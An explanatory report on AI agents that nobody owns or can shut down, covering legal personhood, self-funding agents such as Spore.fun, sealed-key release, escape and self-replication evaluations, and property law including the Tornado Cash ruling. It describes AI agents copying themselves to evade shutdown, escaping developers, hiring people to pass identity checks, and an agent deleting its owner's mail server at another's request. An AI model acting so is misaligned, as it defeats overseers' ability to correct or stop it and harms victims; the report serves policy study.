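# AI systems that nobody owns or can shut down: legal status, refuge between countries, and what governments can do

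## Ownership, control and the power to stop an AI system

An AI system normally has people or companies that built it, pay for its computers, and can switch it off. If it does harm, a regulator can order them to stop it and a court can make them pay. Lawyers and computer scientists have begun to write about AI systems that may have nobody in these roles, because the owner has died or gone out of business, because the system earns the money for its own servers, or because copies of it have spread further than anyone can trace. A government dealing with such a system has to work out whom it can order to stop it and who is responsible for the harm.

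A trained AI model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and copying the weights leaves the original in place. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a bank account or other software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a public register of agents, defines an agent as a system that selects and takes actions without a human approving each one. The definition includes an agent made by another agent, even if it is a copy of its maker. Besides its weights, an agent has instructions, a memory, passwords and perhaps money. Different companies may hold these parts, so people can lose control of one part of an agent and keep control of another.

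Most legal systems divide the world into persons and objects. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties of its own. A legal object, such as a car or a dog, has none. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that the law recognises human beings as persons but makes companies persons by legal act. A company is a juristic person, meaning a legal person that is not a human being. The paper reports that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter. When an object causes harm, courts either trace the harm back to a person or treat it as an act of God for which nobody is liable. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable and rejected its argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

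An owner is a person who holds court-enforceable property rights over a system. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes ownership as a bundle of rights, which usually includes the right to transfer, modify or destroy the thing owned. A system is ownerless if nobody holds such rights. A controlling party is a person or body that can in practice direct, change or stop a system, whether or not they own it. Examples include a hosting company that runs the only server and a person who has stolen the system's password.

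### Four conditions that can hold separately

Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist for the South African news site Daily Maverick, argued in 2026 that AI agents need legal personhood because, with an unnamed agent, "there is no one to summon, fine or shut down". Giving the agent a legal name may give a court somebody to summon, but it doesn't provide money to pay a fine or a way to shut the agent down. Discussions of AI systems that nobody owns or can shut down tend to mix four conditions, any one of which can hold without the other three: no owner in law, no controlling party in fact, no practical means of stopping the system, and nobody answerable for what it does.

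An AI system without an owner may still be easy to shut down. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles from the web, mails them to subscribers, collects the fees and pays its own bills. If its founder gave it up and nobody took it over, it might have no owner, though whether a founder can shed ownership so easily is a separate legal question. The newsletter runs on a rented server, so the hosting company could switch it off the same day. The founder may still have to pay for any harm. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law typically places liability on developers, deployers or operators, and a person can be any of these without being the owner. The missing owner matters to the state even if the newsletter harms no one. Fagan is chiefly worried about tax, because a service whose profits the tax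 office cannot trace to anyone can undercut competitors that pay tax.

An owner can also lose control of an AI system and still own it. Suppose a woman runs her agent as a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that runs by itself, and loses the only key to it. She still owns the agent, and a court can still hold her responsible for launching it, but neither she nor any other single person can direct it. The many people who run the blockchain can still stop it by agreeing to change the network's rules. The people running one blockchain did this in 2016 to halt The DAO, an investment fund made of smart contracts. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) cites the episode to show how hard such programs are to stop, but it also shows that many people acting together can sometimes stop a program that no single party could.

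A company whose model has leaked still owns the model and controls the copy on its own machines. Anyone else who runs a copy controls that copy and can be sued for what they do with it. But there is no longer a practical way to stop every copy, because a court can order only the holders it can find to delete theirs.

Even when an owner can easily shut down an AI agent, it may be unclear who is responsible for what the agent does. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. Blame could fall on the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to the machine, or the company that trained the model. A court would have difficulty choosing among these five, but it could do so. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*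 (2026) considers a harder case, in which the agent had never behaved dangerously before and its user may therefore lack the knowledge that liability requires. The paper suggests a rule modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of an escaped animal of a dangerous species liable without proof of fault. It concedes that foreseeability would probably still matter under such a rule, because a court would have to ask whether the user knew the agent was dangerous.

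Blycha and colleagues leave deployers much less room to claim that harm was unforeseeable. They argue that a deployer ought to know this kind of harm can happen, because agents have exceeded their instructions in published incidents, and that negligence law does not require anyone to foresee exactly how it happens. This seems the better view for civil claims. It helps less with crimes that require knowledge or intent, where a prosecutor may have nobody to charge even if the agent is owned and controllable.

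A government that keeps these conditions separate can see which remedy it still has. It needs a controlling party to carry out an order to stop, while a claim for damages requires an answerable person with assets. Finding an owner guarantees neither. Leibo and colleagues expect that requiring every agent to have a named human or company as its sponsor would fail in the cases that matter most, where the sponsor has died or has hidden behind anonymous companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that legal doctrine attributes harm to a principal, the person for whom an agent acts. An agent may have no accountable principal because somebody set it up to act on its own behalf or because it outlived the one it had.

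### How hard a system is to stop

Some group of people could usually shut down an AI system that is said to be impossible to shut down. The useful questions are who would have to act, how fast, and what they would have to spend or give up. It also matters whether the aim is to suspend the system or delete it. Suspension stops the system but keeps its weights and stored state so it can be restarted, while deletion destroys all known copies.

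Qu and colleagues offer a scale with four levels. At the lowest level, a human sponsor pays for the agent and can end it by closing the program or cancelling its passwords. At the second level, the agent earns enough to cover its own spending. They write this threshold as E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period and C is its spending in that period on running the model, on tools, servers and transaction fees, and on failed attempts. Withdrawing the sponsor's money no longer stops the agent, but the host can still shut down the server, however much money the agent has. At the third level, the agent rents space from other hosts and starts copies of itself there. Agents at the top level also rewrite their own methods as platforms change their defences.

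The largest change comes when an agent can copy itself to other hosts, because no single host can then shut it down. On this account, the agent persists if it starts new copies faster than others remove them. An agent that starts ten copies a day while hosts remove eight gains two a day. If the hosts remove twelve, it loses two a day, and sixty copies are gone in a month. These are average rates, though, and a government can try to concentrate removals in a short period. Hosts that act together on one day can remove every copy of an agent that outpaces them in an ordinary week, provided they know where the copies are. Coordination between hosts, and between the countries they are in, may therefore matter more than how fast any one host acts.

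A cryptocurrency wallet lets an AI agent hold and spend money without a bank or a human's approval, but the operator of the agent's server can still turn the server off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "intelligence autonomy", the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, from "execution autonomy", which is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A wallet adds neither, despite its reputation for putting agents beyond human control.

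The other is sealed hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, which is an area of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. An agent that creates its secret keys there can sign payments that nobody else can sign. According to Allen and colleagues, such hardware protects secrets and guards a computation against tampering, while guaranteed uptime is a feature of blockchains. So an operator who cannot read the keys can still cut the power. Doing so may harm the victims, because if the only keys become inaccessible when the machine shuts down, nobody can reach the money that might have compensated them.

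Hu and Fangting make the stronger claim that an agent on a blockchain cannot die, only go bankrupt. It would freeze, they write, when its wallet is empty and revive when anyone adds funds, even decades later. Their paper is a work of speculative design built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035. The claim fits the smart contract better than the AI, because a large model has to run on physical machines that somebody owns. Their list of remaining countermeasures is realistic: websites can delist the agent, issuers of dollar-backed digital coins can freeze its funds, and data services can refuse to deal with it. These measures all deprive the agent of money or business, so they would probably only suspend it, and a new payment could revive it.

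### The example agent

We can use a hypothetical case to test the law and the available remedies. An AI agent holds its own keys in sealed hardware. It sells an online service and uses the proceeds to rent servers in country B. It also manages a company registered in country A. The firm that made the agent no longer exists. The service then fails, costing customers in country C $10 million.

The victims are in C, which has the strongest reason to act. The machines are in B, and the company, the only legal person still connected to the agent, is in A. Nobody claims to own the agent or directs it. The hosts in B can cut off its servers, but that ends the agent only if it has no copies elsewhere, which the example does not specify.

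| Feature of the example | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keys that only the agent can use | Exists |
| Servers that the agent rents for itself | Exists |
| A maker that has disappeared | An ordinary event for a company |
| A service that covers the agent's costs for years | Assumed; the evidence so far is thin |
| A company with no human manager | Assumed; Argentina's government has proposed a law for such companies |
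| A loss of 10 million dollars with nobody behind the agent | Assumed |

The features in the first two rows already occur together. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes networks that sell computing to any buyer, including a program, without an account or a company. It also describes Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts and pay for their own use of AI models. The paper says that no human can intervene to stop these agents, which is probably too strong, because sealed hardware still needs a working machine around it.

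An agent's ability to earn a steady income is the least proven part. Qu and colleagues cite one builder's report of an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and took in about 200 dollars in a week, before costs. They also cite an October 2025 test in which leading agents completed 2.5 per cent of freelance jobs. Later models may do better, and an agent would need only one narrow line of work that pays. Most of the self-funding agents they found made their money by issuing joke cryptocurrencies, a business that a single change in platform policy can end.

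Evidence on whether AI models can copy themselves has also changed. The seven models that AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested in 2025 did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access. By October 2026, Anthropic's researchers had written, in work cited by Blycha and colleagues, that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes laboratories' agents breaking into outside systems, but those agents had a known maker. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote of the "current absence" of fully self-sovereign agents, which can fund, copy and adapt themselves without any human involvement.

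## How an AI system can end up with nobody in control

A developer can give up control of an AI system on purpose, by locking everyone out of it or by publishing its weights. People can also lose control without meaning to. The owner may die or go bankrupt, control may pass to so many people that none of them can exercise it, or the system may copy itself to machines its developer doesn't control. Most of these systems still depend on people who supply them with machines, money or a network connection.

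### Release with sealed keys

A developer who wants an agent to run without human control can have it create its own passwords and wallet keys inside sealed hardware. The developer loses control once the agent has done so. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami had a similar ambition before today's agents existed: they wanted to make artificial agents that live for themselves and are not tools for people. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a program they ran on a test version of Ethereum in 2022.

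*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent called tee_hee_he, whose social media and wallet credentials existed only inside sealed hardware, so no developer could act as the agent while it ran. But the designers built in a timed release so that people could recover the credentials later. Developers who use sealed hardware can therefore choose whether the lockout is permanent.

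Outsiders may struggle to check that a developer has locked itself out. Sealed hardware can produce a signed statement of what is running inside it. However, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that users of rented cloud machines have to trust the cloud provider's own verification service, and that they cannot inspect how Microsoft's version works. A developer's claim to have no control is then only as reliable as the provider's verification, and a developer facing a lawsuit has an obvious reason to make that claim.

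Qu and colleagues offer two reasons a developer might build a fully self-sovereign agent, the top level of their scale, and give up control of it. Platforms can suspend a developer's accounts, so an agent that depends on no single platform may earn more in the long run. Other developers may release an agent as an experiment and not care about profit.

A developer who wants profit will probably keep some control. If the agent and its copies share one wallet with the developer, the developer can withdraw the money they need to keep running. Qu and colleagues also describe a design in which each copy has a private wallet and pays part of its surplus to the developer, and one in which each copy keeps everything it earns. They expect the designs that pay the developer to appear first. Those designs leave a trail of payments to a person, so the agents hardest to trace would probably come from people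 who want no money back.

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues thought several obstacles remained, and they did not expect larger models alone to remove them. Small errors early in a long job can accumulate until the result is useless. An agent that rewrites its own memory or instructions can break things that used to work. Researchers also lacked good tests of whether agents make a profit, because few benchmarks compare an agent's earnings with its spending.

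### What happened on Spore.fun

Spore.fun is the best-documented attempt to release agents of this kind. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which rents out sealed hardware, launched it on 25 December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) is a four-month study of the project, based on 17,214 posts by the original agent, blockchain transactions and interviews with the developers.

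Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X, and used the proceeds to rent hardware. If the total value of an agent's tokens reached $500,000, the software created new agents with slightly altered settings. An agent that did not reach the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself.

The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the next generation, then four, then one. By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants were gone and only the original was still running. It had about $114,000 in its wallet, and its token had a market value of $1.1 million. Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of a dollar an hour for one cheap system. At that rate, the money in the wallet would pay for 13 years. The actual rent may have been much higher, and cryptocurrency can lose its value overnight, but an agent with savings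 could keep running after its income stops.

Human buyers decided which agents kept running. Adam and Eve attracted speculators almost at once, in a market that one developer called "so hot". Fast traders, some of them automated, then began watching for launches and buying up the tokens before ordinary buyers could, which left new agents without funds. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to protect new agents. The agents' income therefore depended on a fashion for joke currencies, and their survival depended partly on fixes by developers who were supposed to have given up control.

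The developers could also terminate any agent at will, according to Hu and Rong, although *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* cites Spore.fun as an example of agents that no human can stop. X could silence the agents too, because it requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools and can suspend accounts it considers inauthentic. Other people could influence the agents without formal power over them. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) explains that holders of a parent agent's token voted on the traits and purpose of its children. Hostile users found that if they repeated an insult until it filled an agent's memory, the agent began to use it. Sealing an agent's keys stops other people from signing for it, but they can still steer it through what they tell it.

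### Publishing the weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights loses control of each copy as soon as someone downloads it. Users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and AISI points out that the developer cannot fix copies on other people's machines.

Publishing a model's weights can free an agent from its model supplier. A company can stop an agent that uses its model over the internet by cutting off access, but an agent with its own copy of published weights needs only a machine to run them on. The agent could also buy the use of a published model from somebody else. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* names Venice.ai as a service that sells this for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. Publication alone does not leave a system with nobody in control, since whoever runs a copy can stop that copy.

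An agent can rely on published models without using much weaker ones. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays this small, a cyber capability that a company now keeps behind its own controls could be available without them in less than a year.

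### Owners who die, go bankrupt or disappear

An agent can carry on unchanged after its owner dies or loses the key to their wallet. Hu and Fangting note that on a blockchain, a dead owner's wallet looks the same as a sleeping owner's. Most agents would probably stop soon after the owner's death because their hosting is charged to the owner's bank card, but an agent that pays from its own wallet would not. When a company fails, a liquidator can take over the systems listed in its records, but an agent that an employee set up under a separate account could keep running unnoticed.

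Hu and Fangting worry most about how such an agent changes after its owner dies. While the owner was alive, somebody could notice and correct its mistakes. Once it has no owner, suppliers may replace its underlying model, its memory fills with whatever it encounters online, and the market rewards any behaviour that keeps it funded. Hu and Fangting call the result a feral agent, by analogy with domestic animals that have gone wild.

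Spore.fun provides a little evidence for this kind of drift. Two of its agents, Adam and Eve, ran identical code but had different conversations on social media. After about two weeks, a developer suggested letting people help design the agents' offspring. Adam rejected the idea and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate memories and to chance, and they do not think either agent had intentions of its own. Two agents over two weeks cannot show what would happen over decades, but their different responses suggest that reading an abandoned agent's code would not be enough to predict its behaviour.

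Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional standard for the year 2035 that would require every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. Once witnesses certified the owner's death, the heir could claim the agent. If the heir did not, a community vote would choose a new caretaker. Hu and Fangting also describe ways to defeat this scheme. A thief could bribe the witnesses to declare a living owner dead, or an heir could have the owner killed. In their last scenario, the agent hires people to pass identity checks for it and becomes its own heir. Stricter identity checks would make this harder but would also make a false identity more valuable.

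These attacks are a serious problem for valuable agents. The scheme would still work in what is likely to be the most common case, where an owner dies and nobody tries to cheat. A timed release like the one in tee_hee_he might handle that case more cheaply, if the hardware gave the keys to a named person when the owner stopped renewing the agent.

### Control divided among token holders

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, manages its rules and funds through smart contracts and the votes of people who hold its tokens. Its founders give up control when they hand the token holders the power to change those contracts. The token holders can then direct or stop an agent that the DAO runs only if enough of them vote.

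Hu and Fangting expect the members of some DAOs to lose interest. Suppose a DAO's rules require the holders of at least 20 per cent of its tokens to take part in any vote. If the holders of only 5 per cent still vote, no proposal can pass, including one to stop the DAO's AI agent, which goes on spending the DAO's money. This can happen without anyone dying or losing a key, and the members may be unable to say when they lost control.

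Control lost in this way is easier to recover than control lost with a key. In the example, someone who bought another 15 per cent of the tokens could reach the required turnout and outvote everyone else who takes part. A regulator could take over the agent this way, and so could a criminal. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, mention known takeover risks on several large blockchain networks whose token holders choose the operators. They also found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI or agents were final, so developers have few settled rules for identifying such agents or limiting what they may do.

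### Escape from a developer

A model escapes when it copies itself to machines outside its developer's control. AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers and broken out of the environments meant to contain them. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes these events from full escape, which it still described as hypothetical in October 2026.

Agents may appear to have escaped when they still have an operator. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes how volunteer researchers found a fleet of agents on the cloud platform of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Nobody had publicly claimed the agents, which were probing a mapping service's protected systems, apparently to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. Tencent later confirmed that they came from tests of other organisations' models, so they were not ownerless.

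AISI tests whether models have the abilities they would need to escape. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) divides self-replication into skills such as buying computing power and passing financial services' identity checks. AISI reports results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

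AISI warns that the tests are simplified versions of real tasks and that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A model would have to complete several steps in a row without being detected. As a rough illustration, a model with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts would improve its chances, though each failure might also alert somebody. The scores measure only ability, which a model might never use. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying there is "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

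*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined whether each of 19 studies measured what it claimed to measure and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. The review rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", its weakest grade, because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. This grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the level of risk. According to the review, researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without acting irresponsibly. The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it cannot establish what later models can do.

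Two sets of tests from 2026 go further. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May, claims to be the first work to combine autonomous hacking with full replication, in which a model copies its weights, its instructions and the software that runs it. Like AISI's tests, it measures only capability. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer lists it among the thresholds for them.

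Business Today's *Anthropic warns of AI may soon hijack smart devices to replicate themselves* reports that Anthropic researchers published the other tests on 12 October. They studied whether small models could spread across cheap household devices. Financial Express's *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, or weights, managed many of the steps but could not reliably complete the whole sequence. Stronger models, including GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, completed it in simplified tests after the researchers removed some security barriers. Anthropic said that no fully autonomous replicator exists yet. If small models keep improving at their recent pace, such systems could be possible by the end of 2026.

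The main difficulty with such a system would be finding every copy. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that it would have "no centralized point to shut off", but that the number of copies might take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month, so defenders who noticed the first copies would have weeks to respond.

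### What an "unstoppable" system still needs

All these systems need computing power and a model. Most also need money and access to a network. The table shows who supplies each of these.

| System | Computing power | Money | Network access | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with sealed keys | The owner of the rented hardware | Customers or token buyers | Internet providers, social media platforms and exchanges | A company selling access, or nobody if the agent has its own weights |
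| Copy of a published model | The person running it, or a host they pay | The person running it | Not needed if it runs on that person's own machine | Nobody, once someone has downloaded it |
| Agent whose owner has gone | Its existing host | Its savings, then its customers | Its existing internet and platform providers | A company selling access, or nobody if the agent has its own weights |
| Agent run by a DAO | A host paid from the DAO's funds | Token holders and customers | Internet providers, platforms and exchanges | A company selling access, or nobody if the agent has its own weights |
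| Escaped model on household devices | The devices' owners, without knowing it | Perhaps none | The devices' internet providers | Nobody, if it carries its own weights |

Computing power always has a human supplier, because somebody owns the machine, and so does network access if the system needs it. Money usually comes from people too. Terminal of Truths, a chatbot with its own social media account, got $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen before it issued a token. A system that runs on hijacked devices could do without money, since it pays no rent. Of these needs, only the model can lose its supplier permanently and still be available, because nobody can withdraw weights that are already on the machine.

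A supplier can stop a system only if it knows what it is supplying and no other supplier takes its place. Both conditions were easy to meet on Spore.fun, because Phala advertised that its servers ran the agents and its own team had built the project. Other agents may be able to replace a host they lose by using the markets Hu and Rong describe, where anyone from a data centre operator to a person at home can rent out spare computing power for cryptocurrency.

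For this reason, Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies and governments can make self-sovereign agents rarer but cannot prevent them entirely. That is plausible for an agent whose model fits on a home computer, but less convincing for the largest models. These need specialised machines that far fewer suppliers can offer, and those suppliers are easier to find and to bring under a court order.

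An escaped model on household devices would be the hardest to cut off, because thousands of people would be running it without knowing. The earliest versions may be easier to stop. Financial Express reports that replicators carrying their own weights would probably come after simpler ones. The simpler ones would presumably have to call a model hosted elsewhere, and its host could disable every copy that relied on it.

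## How the law treats a thing that nobody owns

A court cannot give orders to a thing, so it deals with a dangerous machine or a disputed boat by giving orders to a person, usually the owner, and can fine or jail that person for disobeying. Alexander and colleagues list some of the ways modern law traces harm from an object back to a person. For example, makers are liable for defective products, and owners may be liable for their animals without proof of fault. For cases where a court cannot find such a person, the law has older tools, developed for abandoned goods, wild animals, ships and contraband. These tools depend on somebody being able to take hold of the thing, which is only partly possible with software.

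### Abandoned property and wild animals

An owner can usually abandon a movable thing by deciding to give it up and acting on that decision, for example by leaving a chair on the pavement for anyone to take. Losing a thing does not end ownership, so a woman who loses the key to her agent still owns it. The first person who takes an abandoned thing and means to keep it becomes its owner. English lawyers dispute whether the old owner loses title when abandoning the thing or only when somebody else takes it. On the second view, an abandoned agent that nobody takes still belongs to the person who abandoned it.

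The founder of Fagan's automated newsletter could therefore probably give up ownership, at least in some countries, by publicly renouncing it and deleting the passwords. This would not cancel claims against the founder for harm already done.

Property often passes to the state when its owner ceases to exist. When an English company dissolves, its remaining property goes to the Crown, which can disclaim what it does not want. If the company had built an agent, the Crown could hold the company's rights in it without knowing that the agent exists. Rules like this make ownerless agents rarer than they may seem, but legal ownership doesn't give the state the passwords it may need to control an agent.

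A finder has to take possession, and it is unclear what possessing software means. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the English Court of Appeal held that a firm could not keep a customer's electronic database as security for an unpaid bill, because the law did not treat a database as something a person can possess. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has since confirmed that a digital thing can be property even if it fits neither of the traditional categories, but it leaves courts to decide which digital things qualify. A cryptocurrency coin is a good candidate, because once one person spends it nobody else can. But a finder can copy a file of weights without taking anything away from anyone, which makes it a poor candidate. Two finders could each copy the same abandoned agent and have equally good claims.

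Nobody owns a wild animal until somebody captures it. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a New York court held that a hunter chasing a fox did not yet own it, so another man who killed it could keep it. A captured wild animal that escapes generally becomes unowned again once it is free. The capture rule fits Hu and Fangting's feral agents fairly well, since the first person to obtain such an agent's passwords could claim to have captured it.

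The rule fits an escaped model badly, because the developer would have a strong claim to keep whatever rights it had in the model. Courts have sometimes protected the owners of valuable animals that escaped. In 1927 the Supreme Court of Colorado let a breeder recover the pelt of an escaped silver fox, partly because a tattoo in the fox's ear showed that it had an owner. A public register of agents, such as the one Blycha and colleagues propose, could show that an agent has an owner.

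Neither set of rules requires anyone to take the thing. People would compete for an abandoned agent with a lot of money in its wallet, but they would probably avoid one that had just caused large losses, because whoever takes control of it may be held responsible for what it does next.

### Suing the thing itself

A claimant who cannot find an owner can sometimes sue the thing itself, in an action *in rem*. Sailors owed wages, or the owner of a boat that a ship has struck, can sue the ship by name in the port where it is. An officer of the court arrests the ship, and the owner usually offers security to get it back. If nobody does, the court sells the ship, pays the claimants from the proceeds and gives the buyer title free of the old claims. This works well against owners who hide behind shell companies, though claimants recover no more than the ship is worth unless the owner appears in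 court.

American courts have decided cases against objects, including *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) and a 1941 case against several dozen packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". This form of action lets a court decide who may have the object, and the decision binds everyone with an interest in it, including people the court cannot name. Alexander and colleagues explain that nobody held the wine responsible for anything. The action may descend from the deodand, an older English practice by which the Crown took an object that had caused a death.

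The object must be within the court's territory. An officer can seize a server with an agent on it, but a used server would sell for little, and a rented one belongs to a hosting company that may have done nothing wrong. A judgment about that server would not cover copies of the agent elsewhere. Claimants would also need a new statute, because the rules that let sailors and collision victims sue a ship apply only to ships and their cargo.

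Civil forfeiture is a broader version of this action, in which a government sues an asset that it connects with a crime. Under American federal law, the government must prove the connection on the balance of probabilities, and an owner who did not know of the crime can recover the property. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* in a case filed in 2022 concerns the government's suit against $9,781,900 that was on its way from the United Arab Emirates to Serbia. A New York bank through which the transfer passed had blocked it on the grounds that the recipient was a front for a sanctioned entity.

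An agent that uses cryptocurrency does not need a bank in New York. Qu and colleagues point out that a cryptocurrency network's rules give nobody a way to disable a wallet. Governments do win forfeiture of cryptocurrency, but they need the key or the cooperation of somebody who can move the coins. In 2020 the United States filed a forfeiture suit against about 69,370 bitcoin connected with Silk Road, an online drug market, after the hacker who had taken them agreed to give them up. If an agent's only key is inside sealed hardware, no person can agree to give up its coins. Dollar-backed coins are easier to reach because their issuers can freeze them.

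Forfeiture also requires a crime, and most serious financial crimes require a person who knew or intended something. An ownerless agent may have no such person behind it, so a government might be able to seize its money but have no legal ground for keeping it.

### The Tornado Cash ruling

In November 2024 an American appeals court concluded that nobody could own certain software, whereas somebody could in principle become the owner of a stray fox or an abandoned ship. The case came from Texas and concerned Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits, say, 100 ether in a shared pool, receives a secret password, and later uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a new wallet. Anyone can trace the money if that person is the pool's only user, but matching a withdrawal to a deposit becomes very hard when thousands of people use it.

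North Korean hackers used the service Tornado Cash to launder stolen cryptocurrency. In August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, put the service on its list of blocked persons, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with it. OFAC did not claim that North Korea owned or controlled the software. Six users sued, including a man who had used Tornado Cash to donate anonymously to Ukraine's war effort.

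In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett wrote for three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit that Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts were not property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The act, the main statute in the case, lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Users of Tornado Cash had also argued that it was not a foreign national or person and that it had no interest in the contracts. A lower court had sided with the Treasury on all three points. The appeal court reversed that decision on the property question and did not rule on the other two.

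Its reasoning began with who decides what "property" means. Earlier in 2024, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges must interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. Willett therefore consulted dictionaries from around 1977 and Supreme Court decisions, and concluded that property is something capable of being owned. An owner must have some power over a thing, though not complete power, and a central part of that power is the right to exclude other people.

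He then applied this definition to the pools. The developers could at first change the contracts that ran the pools, but in 2020 they held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently removed anyone's ability to alter, delete or control at least 20 contracts, including the pools. Since then nobody has been able to stop anyone else from using them, and even the sanctions did not prevent the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. The court concluded that nobody could own these contracts, so they were not property and OFAC had no power to block them.

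The Treasury also argued that the pools were contracts or services, since OFAC's regulations define property to include services and "contracts of any nature whatsoever". Willett answered that everything on OFAC's list is something people can own, and that the pools were neither contracts nor services. He reasoned that a contract needs at least two parties, and a pool's user deals only with code. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock, move or unplug it, while nobody can shut down the pools. He added that a service involves human effort, so the pools were closer to tools that people use to provide a service.

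The conclusion that nobody can own this software seems correct, because no court officer could enforce a right to keep people out of the pools. Being unable to exclude others may not be enough by itself to rule out ownership. A landlord who cannot get squatters out still owns the house, but the landlord has a right that an officer could enforce. An awkward consequence is that developers who permanently give up control may put their software beyond the reach of sanctions. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" and left it to Congress to change the statute.

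Developers who keep some control get no such protection. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, a law firm's commentary, points out that many DAOs can still control parts of the networks they run, so the court's reasoning would not seem to apply to them.

### The delisting and the prosecutions

In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025), government lawyers told the trial court that the department had removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. The Treasury presented this as its own decision, citing a review of "novel legal and policy issues" (quoted in Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*). According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, the department had argued in a filing shortly before the removal that taking Tornado Cash off the list would leave the lawsuit with no purpose,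 and had stressed that the appeal court had ruled only on unchangeable contracts. The users wanted a judgment that would prevent new sanctions, and they got one. Keely (2025), in *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*, reported in April that a federal judge in Texas had permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the old ones.

The notice by OFAC (2025) kept sanctions on one person, leaving his property blocked. DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* identifies him as the developer Roman Semenov.

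Criminal courts could also convict the developers, regardless of who owned the code. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of laundering $2.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. It also ordered the seizure of a Porsche and 1.9 million euros in cryptocurrency, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. The sanctions charge concerns the period after August 2022, when prosecutors say Storm kept operating the service despite its listing, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

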